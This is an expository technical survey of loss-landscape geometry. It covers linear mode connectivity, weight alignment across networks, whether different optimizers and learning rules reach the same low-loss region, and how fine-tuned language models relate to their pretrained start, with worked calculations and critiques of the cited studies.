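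If networks are wide enough, their weights can be averaged without alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of separately trained networks in their original order. This reduced accuracy by 0.5 percentage points for fully connected networks on MNIST at 16 times the baseline width, 1.3 points for VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, and 2.7 points for ResNet-20 at 32 times. Aligning the networks first by weight matching made the drop larger, at 7.0 points for VGG-11 and 5.1 for ResNet-20.

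In a toy example, two networks each have two hidden neurons, but network A uses only the first and network B only the second. The neuron in use has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has weights of 0. Both networks compute $\max(x,0)$. Averaging their weights makes all four $\tfrac12$, so each neuron contributes $\tfrac14\max(x,0)$ and the output is $\tfrac12\max(x,0)$. The output keeps its shape because the two networks use different neurons and so don't interfere with each other.

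In very wide networks, training with strong weight decay leaves most neurons in a layer nearly inactive, and the active ones in two separate runs overlap little. At the midpoint of two networks with $L$ layers, the output is then approximately

$$f_{\text{mid}}(x)\approx 2^{-L}\big(f_a(x)+f_b(x)\big).$$

The averaged network therefore predicts the same classes as adding the two networks' scores would. Its scores shrink by half with every layer, which doesn't change the predicted class but raises the cross-entropy loss. The loss barrier disappears only after temperature calibration, which multiplies all the scores by one well-chosen number. The result also depends on how the networks were trained. VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers with a weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.003.

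In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) looked for the order of neurons that minimises this interference rather than distance. The straight path then had a low loss at smaller widths. The calibrated loss also stayed low throughout the triangle whose corners are the two networks and the sum of their weights. The method also combined a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, by adding their weights. Two networks can thus share a low-loss region after learning different tasks, so their connection can't be evidence that they found similar solutions.

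### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Two transformers that compute the same function may differ by a rotation as well as by the order of their neurons, so reordering neurons is not always enough to align them. A transformer passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the list. With some types of normalisation, one can rotate this list, treated as a vector, and adjust every layer's weights to compensate without changing the function.

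Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, included such rotations. They trained small vision transformers on images and small GPT-2-style language models on books, each with six layers, and measured the loss barrier on the straight line between separate runs:

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
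| Weight matching, with rotations | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 multiplies a language model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, by about 1.5. Without alignment, the factor is about 77.

The algorithm learns the alignments by adjusting the reorderings and rotations to lower the loss of mixtures of the two networks. A rotation of a list of 512 numbers, as in the language models, has 130,816 adjustable values. The zeros in the table show that a line without a loss barrier connects some equivalent copy of one network to the other, but not that the two networks are close.

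Two 2026 studies extend the result. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* reports a barrier of 1.68 between two language models with about 10 million weights each. Reordering reduced the barrier to 0.66, and reordering with sign changes reduced it to 0.42. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* describes a method that learns an alignment for both networks at once instead of changing only one. Barriers were near zero for language models with 160 million weights and small for models with billions of weights.

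Mixture-of-experts models contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output. They have an additional symmetry because reordering the experts, along with the corresponding parts of the gate, leaves the output unchanged. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) match the experts first and then the neurons inside each matched pair. Four experts have 24 possible orders, and the order their method chose ranked between second and fifth on average. Loss was low along the straight paths between aligned models for both images and text.

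However, these models were only partly independent. The researchers replaced parts of a pretrained transformer with new experts and trained only the experts, starting from different random weights. The rest of each network was identical, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison of models trained separately from the beginning.

### Connected regions without a centre

Even perfect alignment would leave some redundancy, because real inputs don't vary in every possible way, so different weights can have the same effect on all of them. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks designed to prevent reordering of neurons, for example by fixing some weights at random values. Large families of nearly equivalent solutions can remain even in these networks.

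Suppose two inputs always have the same value $x$, as neighbouring pixels nearly do. A neuron with weights $(3,1)$ on these inputs gets the sum $4x$, and so does a neuron with weights $(1,3)$. The weights are again 2.83 apart, but this time the difference lies inside a single neuron, so reordering neurons can't remove it. Weights of $(3+t,\,1-t)$ give the same sum for any number $t$, including $(103,-99)$ at $t=100$. These solutions form a straight line with no barrier. Two training runs could stop at any two points on it, so networks can be linearly connected without a barrier and still be any distance apart.

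Something else in training has to determine where on the line a run ends. Weight decay, for example, favours $(2,2)$, which has the smallest sum of squares on the line, so two runs with weight decay would tend to finish close together. Without weight decay, gradient descent never moves along the line, because the loss is the same everywhere on it. Each run therefore keeps its initial difference between the two weights.

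## Do different optimizers reach the same region?

Different optimizers started from random weights usually reach solutions that are far apart in weight space. A low-loss path often joins these solutions, but their weights can also differ in size and structure. The evidence is limited because most studies compare runs of a single optimizer, and some of the others measure distances without first reordering the neurons so that they match across networks.

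### SGD and a quasi-Newton method

Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*. At each step, their version of L-BFGS searches along its chosen direction for the point with the lowest loss. It uses all the training images, so it has no batch noise.

They trained four small networks on MNIST, each with tens of thousands of weights: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network that reads each image in strips, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They trained each network with each optimizer from 75 random weight settings and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. From each run they saved the weights with the lowest training loss ("fully trained") and the weights with the lowest test loss ("early-stopped").

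L-BFGS reached much lower training losses than SGD. Its best test losses were about the same as SGD's, but its test loss then rose sharply with further training in every network except the autoencoder.

To measure barriers, they joined pairs of solutions $\omega_i$ and $\omega_j$ by the path

$$\omega(t)=t\,\omega_i+(1-t)\,\omega_j+\sum_{n=1}^{10}b_n\sin(n\pi t).$$

The sine terms are zero at both ends, so the path always connects the two solutions. An algorithm adjusts the coefficients $b_n$ to lower the loss along the path. Across 300 random pairs in each group, the highest loss on the path was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions, except, again, in the autoencoder. Training L-BFGS for longer raised the barriers in only two of the four networks, so it didn't reliably isolate the solutions.

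L-BFGS solutions also had larger weights. The table gives the standard deviation of the weights in each group:

| Network | SGD, early-stopped | L-BFGS, early-stopped | L-BFGS, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.234 |
| Convolutional | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.108 |
| Recurrent | 0.259 | 0.476 | 0.733 |
| Autoencoder | 0.085 | 0.161 | 0.160 |

Part of the difference comes from the amount of training, because an optimizer that lowers the cross-entropy loss further tends to end with larger weights. When Yu and Morozov compared early-stopped SGD weights with fully trained L-BFGS weights, the two formed separate clusters in all four networks. When they used early-stopped weights for both optimizers, the clusters nearly merged in the fully connected and convolutional networks but stayed separate in the other two.

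They describe L-BFGS minima as sharper, but they inferred this from the barriers and didn't measure curvature.

### What unaligned weights can show

Yu and Morozov do not describe reordering neurons before measuring distances, so they may be comparing neurons that play different roles. This matters most for their finding that the centres of the two groups are close together, which could suggest that both optimizers explore the same part of weight space.

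Unrelated solutions would produce the same result. The fully connected network has 42,200 weights. Suppose that each of its 48 SGD solutions and 48 L-BFGS solutions were a list of independent random numbers with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.103 for SGD and 0.234 for L-BFGS. Each SGD solution would be about 21 from zero and each L-BFGS solution about 48. The average of 48 unrelated lists is closer to zero than the lists themselves by a factor of about $\sqrt{48}\approx6.9$, so the two centres would be only about 7.6 apart. They would look close compared with the spread of the solutions, even though the solutions had nothing in common.

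Larger weights also account for much of the greater spread of L-BFGS solutions. Two perpendicular vectors of length 21 are about 30 apart, while two of length 48 are about 68 apart. Yu and Morozov found no strongly preferred direction in either group of solutions, and the clusters separated only under a method sensitive to distance, so the groups differ mainly in the length of their weight vectors.

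The difference in barriers is stronger evidence. Neuron order is equally random in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain by itself why SGD solutions are better connected, though aligning the neurons might lower the barriers more for one optimizer than for the other. But every path joined two solutions from the same optimizer, so the study doesn't show how high the barrier is between an SGD solution and an L-BFGS solution. We would need to know that to decide whether they share a region.

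### How AdamW and Muon limit the weights

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, made that comparison for two optimizers used to train language models, AdamW and Muon. Both apply weight decay. If $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\,u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the optimizer's own update. AdamW rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so every entry of $u_t$ has a size of about 1 at most. When a weight reaches $1/\lambda$, the decay removes $\eta$ from it and the update can add back only about $\eta$, so it stops growing. If AdamW converges, then, no weight is larger than $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the limit is 10.

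Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon changes the update so that all the update's singular values are about 1. By the same reasoning, the limit $1/\lambda$ applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix rather than to each weight.

The two limits favour different matrices. A 100-by-100 matrix filled with ones has a largest weight of 1 but a largest singular value of 100, because all its weights act together along one direction. If the ones are only on the diagonal, the largest weight and the largest singular value are both 1. The two matrices are therefore the same size under AdamW's limit, but the first is 100 times larger under Muon's. As a result, Muon tends to spread a matrix's strength over many directions.

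### Connected solutions in wide networks

For two-layer ReLU networks, the researchers proved that the zero-loss solutions within one optimizer's limit form a connected set if the network is wide enough. One can move between any two of them without raising the loss or breaking the limit. For Muon, the proof has two steps:

1. Each ReLU neuron is active on some training examples and inactive on the rest. If two neurons are active on the same examples and their outgoing weights have the same sign, one can gradually merge them. If $P$ activity patterns are possible, at most $2P$ neurons stay in use.
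2. If the network has at least $4P$ neurons, one can move the active neurons of solution A into one half of the layer and those of solution B into the other. Multiplying A's weights by $\sqrt{1-t}$ and B's by $\sqrt t$, and raising $t$ from 0 to 1, fades A out while B fades in. Each neuron's output depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so the network's output is $(1-t)y+ty=y$ throughout.

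AdamW needs a more complicated argument and a width that depends on the weight decay.

Like the averaging of very wide networks without alignment, the proof depends on spare neurons, and it can need an enormous number of them. With 100 training examples of two numbers each, $P$ is about 200, so 800 neurons are enough. With 1,000 examples of ten numbers each, $P$ can be about $5\times10^{21}$. The theorem shows that connection is possible in principle, but it can't explain why practical networks are connected.

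In sufficiently wide networks, all zero-loss solutions are connected, so a zero-loss path also joins AdamW solutions to Muon solutions. That path may have to exceed both limits. If the weight decay is weak, both limits are loose and the two sets of solutions can overlap. With stronger decay, they may separate.

### A barrier between optimizers

In a narrow network, AdamW and Muon can prefer solutions that no zero-loss path connects. The general construction by Zhang, Kim and colleagues uses two hidden neurons and training inputs in opposite pairs, and its smallest version is easy to check by hand. Suppose the inputs are $(0.8,0.2)$, $(-0.8,1.8)$ and their opposites, $(-0.8,-0.2)$ and $(0.8,-1.8)$, and the correct output is always 1. If both outgoing weights are 1, two kinds of solution exist, apart from reordering and rescaling the neurons. The limits in the table are the lowest that allow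 each kind after the best rescaling between layers:

| Incoming weights of the two neurons | AdamW limit needed | Muon limit needed |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| $(1.25,0)$ and $(-1.25,0)$ | 1.12 | 1.58 |

With an AdamW limit of 1.05 only the first solution is possible, and with a Muon limit of 1.6 only the second.

Along any continuous path from one solution to the other, the first neuron's sum on the input $(-0.8,1.8)$ changes from $+1$ to $-1$, so at some point it is zero. At that point the neuron outputs 0 on both this input and its opposite. The other neuron can be active on only one of the two, so the network outputs 0 for at least one example whose correct answer is 1. The squared loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$ is therefore at least $\tfrac12$ there. Reordering the neurons doesn't avoid this, because the two solutions divide the examples differently between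 the neurons.

The separation requires carefully chosen weight decay. The limit is $1/\lambda$, so in this example AdamW needs a $\lambda$ between about 0.89 and 1, and Muon needs one between about 0.59 and 0.63. At the more usual value of 0.1, both solutions satisfy both limits, so the limits are no reason to expect the optimizers to reach different solutions. The example proves that optimizers can end up in disconnected regions, but not that they normally do.

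### A path from AdamW to Muon in language models

The researchers also trained GPT-2-style language models with up to about 50 million weights from separate random starts. They aligned the models using the learned reorderings and rotations of Theus and colleagues, then joined them by two straight segments that meet at a trainable bend.

Between models from the same optimizer, straight paths had loss barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 on five text collections, and the bent paths lowered them to between 0.01 and 0.06. The spread of strength in the weight matrices hardly changed along these paths. The researchers measured it by the stable rank,

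$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a weight matrix. If 100 singular values are equal, the stable rank is 100. If one is 10 and the other 99 are 1, it is only about 2.

Along the path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the stable rank more than doubled while the loss stayed nearly flat:

| Position on the path | 0 (AdamW) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 (Muon) |
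|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 60.6 | 61.1 | 77.8 | 100.3 | 108.1 | 123.3 | 139.9 |
| Loss on new text | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.55 | 3.52 | 3.48 |

Along the path, the loss rises at most about 0.06 above a straight line between the two end losses. After alignment, the two models are therefore in the same low-loss region, though their weights are clearly different. The result is weaker evidence about how special that region is, because the bend in the path is itself a full-size network that the researchers trained to have a low loss. They didn't measure how densely solutions fill the region around the path.

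### The same starting weights

Different random starting weights can make networks differ regardless of the optimizer. To avoid this, *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six optimizers given the same starting weights and the same training text in the same order. Three of them, including Adam, rescale the update to each weight separately, and the other three, including Muon, use the structure of whole weight matrices. In language models with 124 million weights, different optimizers still led to weights and internal activations with low similarity, although the models' predictions had much in common.

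All six networks began with their neurons in the same order, so differences in neuron order are a less likely explanation here than for networks with separate random starts. They remain a possible explanation because the networks moved far from their starting weights, and each optimizer may have given the same neuron a different role.

The optimizer also affects how much the starting point matters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026) reports experiments that varied the size of the random starting weights. With batches of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training data in every case, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Across starting sizes, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 percentage points for Adam and 4.0 for Muon. Adam, AdamW and Muon brought networks with different starting scales to a similar overall weight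 size, whereas SGD largely kept the original differences.

This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that the starting weights strongly affect how well SGD generalises. It also means that separate SGD runs don't always reach the same kind of region. The other optimizers' weights can be similar in size without being close together, though, since two points on a sphere can be on opposite sides of it.

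### The optimizer as a choice of solution

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose an optimizer for the kind of solution it finds as well as for its speed. In their view, the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer further limits which of them training can reach. An optimizer can steer early training, when the weights still jump between valleys, and so determine where the rest of training takes place.

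Pascanu and colleagues give the example of networks that learn several tasks in turn and forget the earlier ones. Plain gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight as if the other weights stayed fixed, so it tends to overshoot and then correct itself. They think this wasted movement makes a network use more of its capacity than it needs. Shampoo, an optimizer that also accounts for how weights affect one another, should waste less movement.

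In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. In each of ten trials, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot least, and their hidden activations varied along fewer directions. In another test, networks learned the digits in pairs, starting with 0 and 1. After training on every pair, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last, whereas the one trained with Shampoo retained some accuracy on the earlier pairs.

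They argue for their other example without running an experiment. They treat Power-propagation, an earlier method for training networks with few large weights, as a choice of optimizer. If one multiplies the step for each weight $\theta$ by $|\theta|$, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights should tend to stay near zero. The earlier work on Power-propagation had shown that one can delete many such weights after training with little loss of accuracy. Training is slower and harder to tune, which Pascanu and colleagues accept in exchange for a sparser network.

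The examples are small, and the researchers compare them to thought experiments. The experiments measure only forgetting and activations. They show that optimizers find different kinds of network, but not how far apart those networks are in weight space, so the networks could still lie in a single large region.

Pascanu and colleagues also raise an objection to their own position, which is that one could get the same effect by changing the network's coordinates instead of its optimizer. For a positive weight, we could write $\theta=\phi^2$ and apply ordinary gradient descent to $\phi$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$, the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is $2\phi g$, and a small step of size $\eta$ changes $\theta$ by about

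$$2\phi\cdot(-\eta\cdot2\phi g)=-4\eta\,\theta g .$$

Apart from the constant, this is gradient descent on $\theta$ with every step multiplied by the weight. They reply that the optimizer is sometimes easier to change, especially for a large model that already exists.

The objection also applies to flat regions. The substitution leaves every function and its loss unchanged but stretches the space near zero, so regions with many small weights have more volume. The volume of a region therefore depends on the coordinates, and the same bias can look like a property of the optimizer in one set of coordinates and of the landscape in another.

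### Learning rules other than backpropagation

SGD, L-BFGS, AdamW and Muon all use exact gradients computed by backpropagation. Comparing the weights they find with those found by methods that don't use exact gradients would be a stronger test of whether very different algorithms reach the same region, but there is very little such evidence.

Direct feedback alignment is one such method. It sends the error from the output to each hidden layer through fixed random numbers, whereas backpropagation passes the error back through the network's own weights. This works because the network adapts to the feedback. *Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) shows that in shallow networks, the weights first align with the random numbers until the feedback points roughly in the direction that reduces the error, and then the network fits the data.

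The random feedback weights also decide which of several equivalent solutions the network reaches. In a network with sigmoidal units, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Backpropagation can end at either version, but feedback alignment ends at the one whose outgoing weights agree best with the feedback. Reversing the signs does change the output of a ReLU network, so each ReLU neuron needs feedback of the right sign from the start. If the task requires two neurons with positive outgoing weights, the feedback in a network with exactly two neurons has the right signs with probability $\tfrac14$. With eight neurons, the probability that at least two have positive feedback is about 96%.

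Refinetti and colleagues trained deeper networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the cosine between the weights of separate runs. The cosine was at most 0.01 for backpropagation but between 0.5 and 1 for feedback-alignment runs that used the same random feedback.

Neuron order probably explains part of this contrast. With shared feedback, each neuron has the same feedback weights in every run, which encourages it to take on the same role. With backpropagation, the roles vary by chance between runs, which alone can keep the cosine near zero. The comparison shows that random feedback selects a region, but it includes no distances between a backpropagation network and a feedback-alignment network. Feedback alignment also often fails to train convolutional networks, so it doesn't always reach a good solution.

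For predictive coding, in which each layer learns from local prediction errors, the evidence is a by-product of a study on another subject. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, trained small convolutional networks on 8,000 images and reported how far the weights moved from a shared starting point in a single run. These figures put bounds on the distance between the two trained networks, here as a share of the length of the starting weights:

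| Layer | Moved by backpropagation | Moved by predictive coding | Distance between the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 2.1% | 27–32% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 7.2% | 83–98% |
| 3 | 119.2% | 0.0% | 119% |

The networks are far apart mainly because predictive coding hardly changed the weights, and in the third layer it didn't change them at all. The distance is therefore weak evidence of where a predictive-coding network would end up if it learned as much as the other network. Leutenegger also trained networks with feedback alignment, but they started from weights on a different scale, so the distances aren't comparable.

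There is even less research on this question for evolutionary methods, which randomly change the weights and keep the versions that do best. No published study seems to compare their final weights with those found by backpropagation after aligning the neurons.

### What a defender of dense regions can reply

The dense-region explanation can still hold if L-BFGS ends elsewhere. L-BFGS has neither batch noise nor a fixed step size, so two of the mechanisms that should push SGD towards flat regions don't apply to it, and one would expect its solutions to be further apart and separated by higher barriers. But the explanation then covers only algorithms with certain properties, and the agreement in early-stopped test loss between SGD and L-BFGS must have another cause.

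The two-neuron barrier is easier to reconcile with the theory, which predicts dense regions only when a network has many more weights than it needs. In its general form, this network has $2d+2$ weights and $2d$ training examples, so it is barely overparameterized. Each disconnected piece of its solution set is a single solution, apart from rescaling, so neither optimizer has a dense region to find.

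The defender can also say that distances between unaligned networks are the wrong test. Pittorino and colleagues found that flat solutions were closer together than sharp ones after alignment, though all of them came from versions of SGD. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes a more demanding test with three separately trained SGD networks. The researchers reordered the neurons in two of them to match the third, then measured the barrier between those two. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, which supports the idea that very wide SGD networks share a common region. However, it was higher than when the two networks were aligned directly, and the test included no other optimizer.

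The path between AdamW and Muon is the best evidence that a shared region can extend across optimizers. But if one region contains matrices with stable ranks of 61 and 140, two networks can both be in it and still have very different weights. A shared region could still explain why they perform alike if good networks fill the whole region, but showing this requires evidence that good networks are dense there as well as connected. One could test this directly by training networks with several optimizers, aligning them, and measuring the local entropy around each solution and the distances between solutions from different optimizers, using aligned random networks as the baseline.

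## What happens when training starts from the same pretrained model?

Networks that start from the same pretrained model usually stay close together, and the loss often stays low along the straight line between them. Their shared starting point and the short distance they move in training can explain this without a dense region that attracts them. Experiments with language models mostly support this explanation. Very different algorithms can change a pretrained model in nearly unrelated directions and still reach similar accuracy. Large pretrained models may also have many good task-specific models around them, but researchers dispute the main evidence for this.

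### A shared start

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Shorter training, called fine-tuning or post-training, then adapts it to particular tasks. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights.

If the pretrained weights form a vector of length 100 and two training runs each move a distance of 5 from it, the resulting networks are at most 10 apart, whatever the loss landscape looks like. Two unrelated vectors of length 100 are about 141 apart. The neurons also start in the same order in both runs, so there is much less need to align them.

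Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much training two networks must share before a straight low-loss path joins them. They trained an image network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different random batches. When they copied the network before any training, the error on the line between the finished networks rose to the level of random guessing, except in a small network for handwritten digits. This rise in error disappeared when the copies shared the first 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, or 20% for ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet. Copies made later also have less time to separate, so they repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 with a full training run after the split and got the same result.

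Copies made before training had identical starting weights but ended in different regions, so a shared starting point is not enough by itself. The networks must also share early training. This is evidence against a single dense region that attracts every run, but there could be many such regions, with early training selecting one. The copies may also have given different roles to the same neurons. Frankle and colleagues compared them without reordering the neurons, so the networks may be more similar than they appeared.

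Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share a much longer stage of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 on new sets of images, starting either from weights pretrained on ImageNet or from random weights. On one set of photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 apart in weight space, while two networks trained from random weights were 815 apart. There was no barrier between the fine-tuned networks, but there was one between the networks trained from random weights, even when they started from the same random weights.

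The distances also show that fine-tuned networks move partly in the same direction. A fine-tuned network was 165 from the pretrained weights, so two that moved in unrelated directions would be about 233 apart. They were 193 apart, which implies a cosine of about 0.3 between their weight changes. Training on the same task would produce this, as would anything else that pushes both runs the same way, such as weight decay.

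*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained start the most important reason why straight low-loss paths join language models, but a shared start doesn't guarantee such paths. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and the random start of their final layer. They fell into two groups, with low loss barriers inside each group and high ones between them. The groups handled unusual sentences differently, and sharpness was a poor predictor of this difference. One pretrained start can therefore lead to more than one basin, and flatness doesn't reliably show which basin a network is in.

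### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Comparisons between backpropagation and evolutionary methods are missing for networks trained from scratch, but one exists for pretrained models. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, using two methods:

- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the better-than-average answers more likely.
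- Evolution strategies (ES) computes no gradient. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model, adds small random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then moves the model towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly.

Accuracy on the four tasks was similar, although ES needed 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300:

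| Task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES and GRPO changed the weights very differently. After training on Countdown, the ES model was at a distance of 87.3 from the pretrained weights, and the GRPO model was at a distance of 1.00. The cosine between the two changes was 0.0001. GRPO changed 88% of the weights by less than 0.00001, compared with 4% for ES. Yet accuracy didn't collapse at any of the three points that Hoy and colleagues tested on the straight line between the two models.

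These distances are hard to reconcile with the claim that good solutions lie near one another. The GRPO and ES models solve equally many Countdown puzzles, while the pretrained model solves a fifth of the puzzles. Yet the GRPO model is 87 times closer to the pretrained model than to the ES model. In this case, distance in weight space gives almost no information about ability.

### Why evolution strategies moves so far

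Hoy and colleagues explain the difference with a random walk. The ES update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise direction for copy $i$, $Z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a weight has no effect on the score, $Z_i$ is unrelated to the noise in that weight, so each step moves it by a random amount with variance $\alpha^2/N$. For $d$ such weights and $T$ steps, the expected squared distance from the start is

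$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With $\alpha=0.00075$, $T=100$, $N=30$ and $d=4.02$ billion, the formula gives a squared distance of about 7,540, or a distance of 86.8. The measured distance was 87.3. For one model trained on all four tasks in turn, for 400 steps altogether, the formula gives 173.7 and the measured distance was 173.0. Almost all the movement is therefore what ES would produce if changing the weights had no effect on performance. In the idealised version of the theory, gradient descent doesn't move along directions where the loss is flat, so it stays close to the start.

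The result supports the idea that solutions have a very large number of flat directions around them, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is drawn to a particular region. A random walk doesn't head toward any region, and the ES model keeps moving away as training continues. The directions are also flat only for the tasks being trained. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% as ES learned the four tasks, while GRPO ended at 78.3%.

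### What a cosine of 0.0001 means

Suppose two updates contain the same useful change, of length 1, and each also contains independent noise of length 100, spread over 100 million directions that don't affect the task. The useful change contributes $1/(1+100^2)\approx0.0001$ to the cosine similarity between the updates. The noise contributes a random amount, typically about $1/\sqrt{100{,}000{,}000}=0.0001$ in either direction. The updates would look about as unrelated as two updates of pure noise, even though both contain the same useful change.

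This could explain how ES and GRPO do equally well, but the measurements fit it poorly. Only ES has the large random walk. Once both methods have converged, the simplified theory makes the ES update equal to the GRPO update plus noise, which would give a cosine of about $1.00/87.3=0.011$. The measured cosine is about 0.0001, roughly 100 times smaller. That is still about six times the typical chance value for 4 billion weights, 0.000016, so the updates do seem to share something. If they share one identical useful change and nothing else, its length is about $\sqrt{0.0001\times87.3\times1.00}\approx0.09$. Either less than a tenth of the length of GRPO's update is useful, or the two methods found partly different ways to solve the task.

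Hoy and colleagues get a closer match, 0.00016, by predicting a cosine of about $\sqrt{r/d}$, where $r$ is the number of directions that matter to the task. But they assume that $r$ is about 100 and leave a proper estimate to later work, and the rule doesn't account for how far each method moved.

The cosine between the weight updates from two runs of the same method is a useful baseline. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA. This method freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small addition to them as the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts out random. When ordinary supervised training and two variants of it began from the same random matrix, the cosines between their updates were about 0.97. Two runs of the same training method from different random matrices had a cosine between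 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the step size, so a high cosine can come from shared random numbers. The loss at the midpoint between those two runs was still only 0.004 higher, so runs with a low cosine may lie in the same basin.

The pretrained model also influences which weights change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models trained from the same pretrained model by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. In one group of weights, 58% of those that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the pretrained weights in a way that left the model's function unchanged, as expected if the shared starting weights, rather than the algorithm or the task, determine where the changes fall.

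### Random guesses around a pretrained model

The region around a pretrained model could still be dense in good solutions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of a pretrained language model and recording how often its accuracy on a task rose by at least a chosen amount. The share of noisy copies that improved this much rose steadily with model size across the Qwen2.5 models they tested, which had from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

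RandOpt uses random noise as a training method. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and lets those 50 vote on each new question. If one copy in 100 is better than the original, 5,000 copies will include about 50 improved models, but if only one in a billion is better, they will almost certainly include none. RandOpt improved the smallest models only a little, helped much more from about 1.5 billion weights upwards, and achieved almost nothing on models with random weights. In most tests with larger models, it matched or beat GRPO and ES for the same amount of training computation. Voting also helps those methods, and the differences shrank when all three used it.

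The share of improved copies is the same kind of quantity as local entropy for continuous weights. For a model with 3 billion weights, even a share of one in a million gives a local entropy of about $-0.000000005$, just below the maximum of zero. But a "solution" here only has to score somewhat better on a benchmark, which is a far weaker requirement than fitting every training example. The improved copies also differ from one another, since noise that helped with one task tended to harm others. Gan and Isola point out that pretraining averages over many tasks, so the pretraining loss can be flat where the loss for each separate task is not.

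If good models are this common around the starting point, different fine-tuning algorithms should do about equally well, even if none is especially drawn to dense regions. This is a local version of the volume hypothesis. It doesn't explain why pretraining reaches such a place, which may depend more on the variety of the training data than on the algorithm. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue simple curves. Adding noise to its weights produced useful variants after training on many kinds of curve, but very little variety after training on straight lines alone.

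### The same gains with frozen weights

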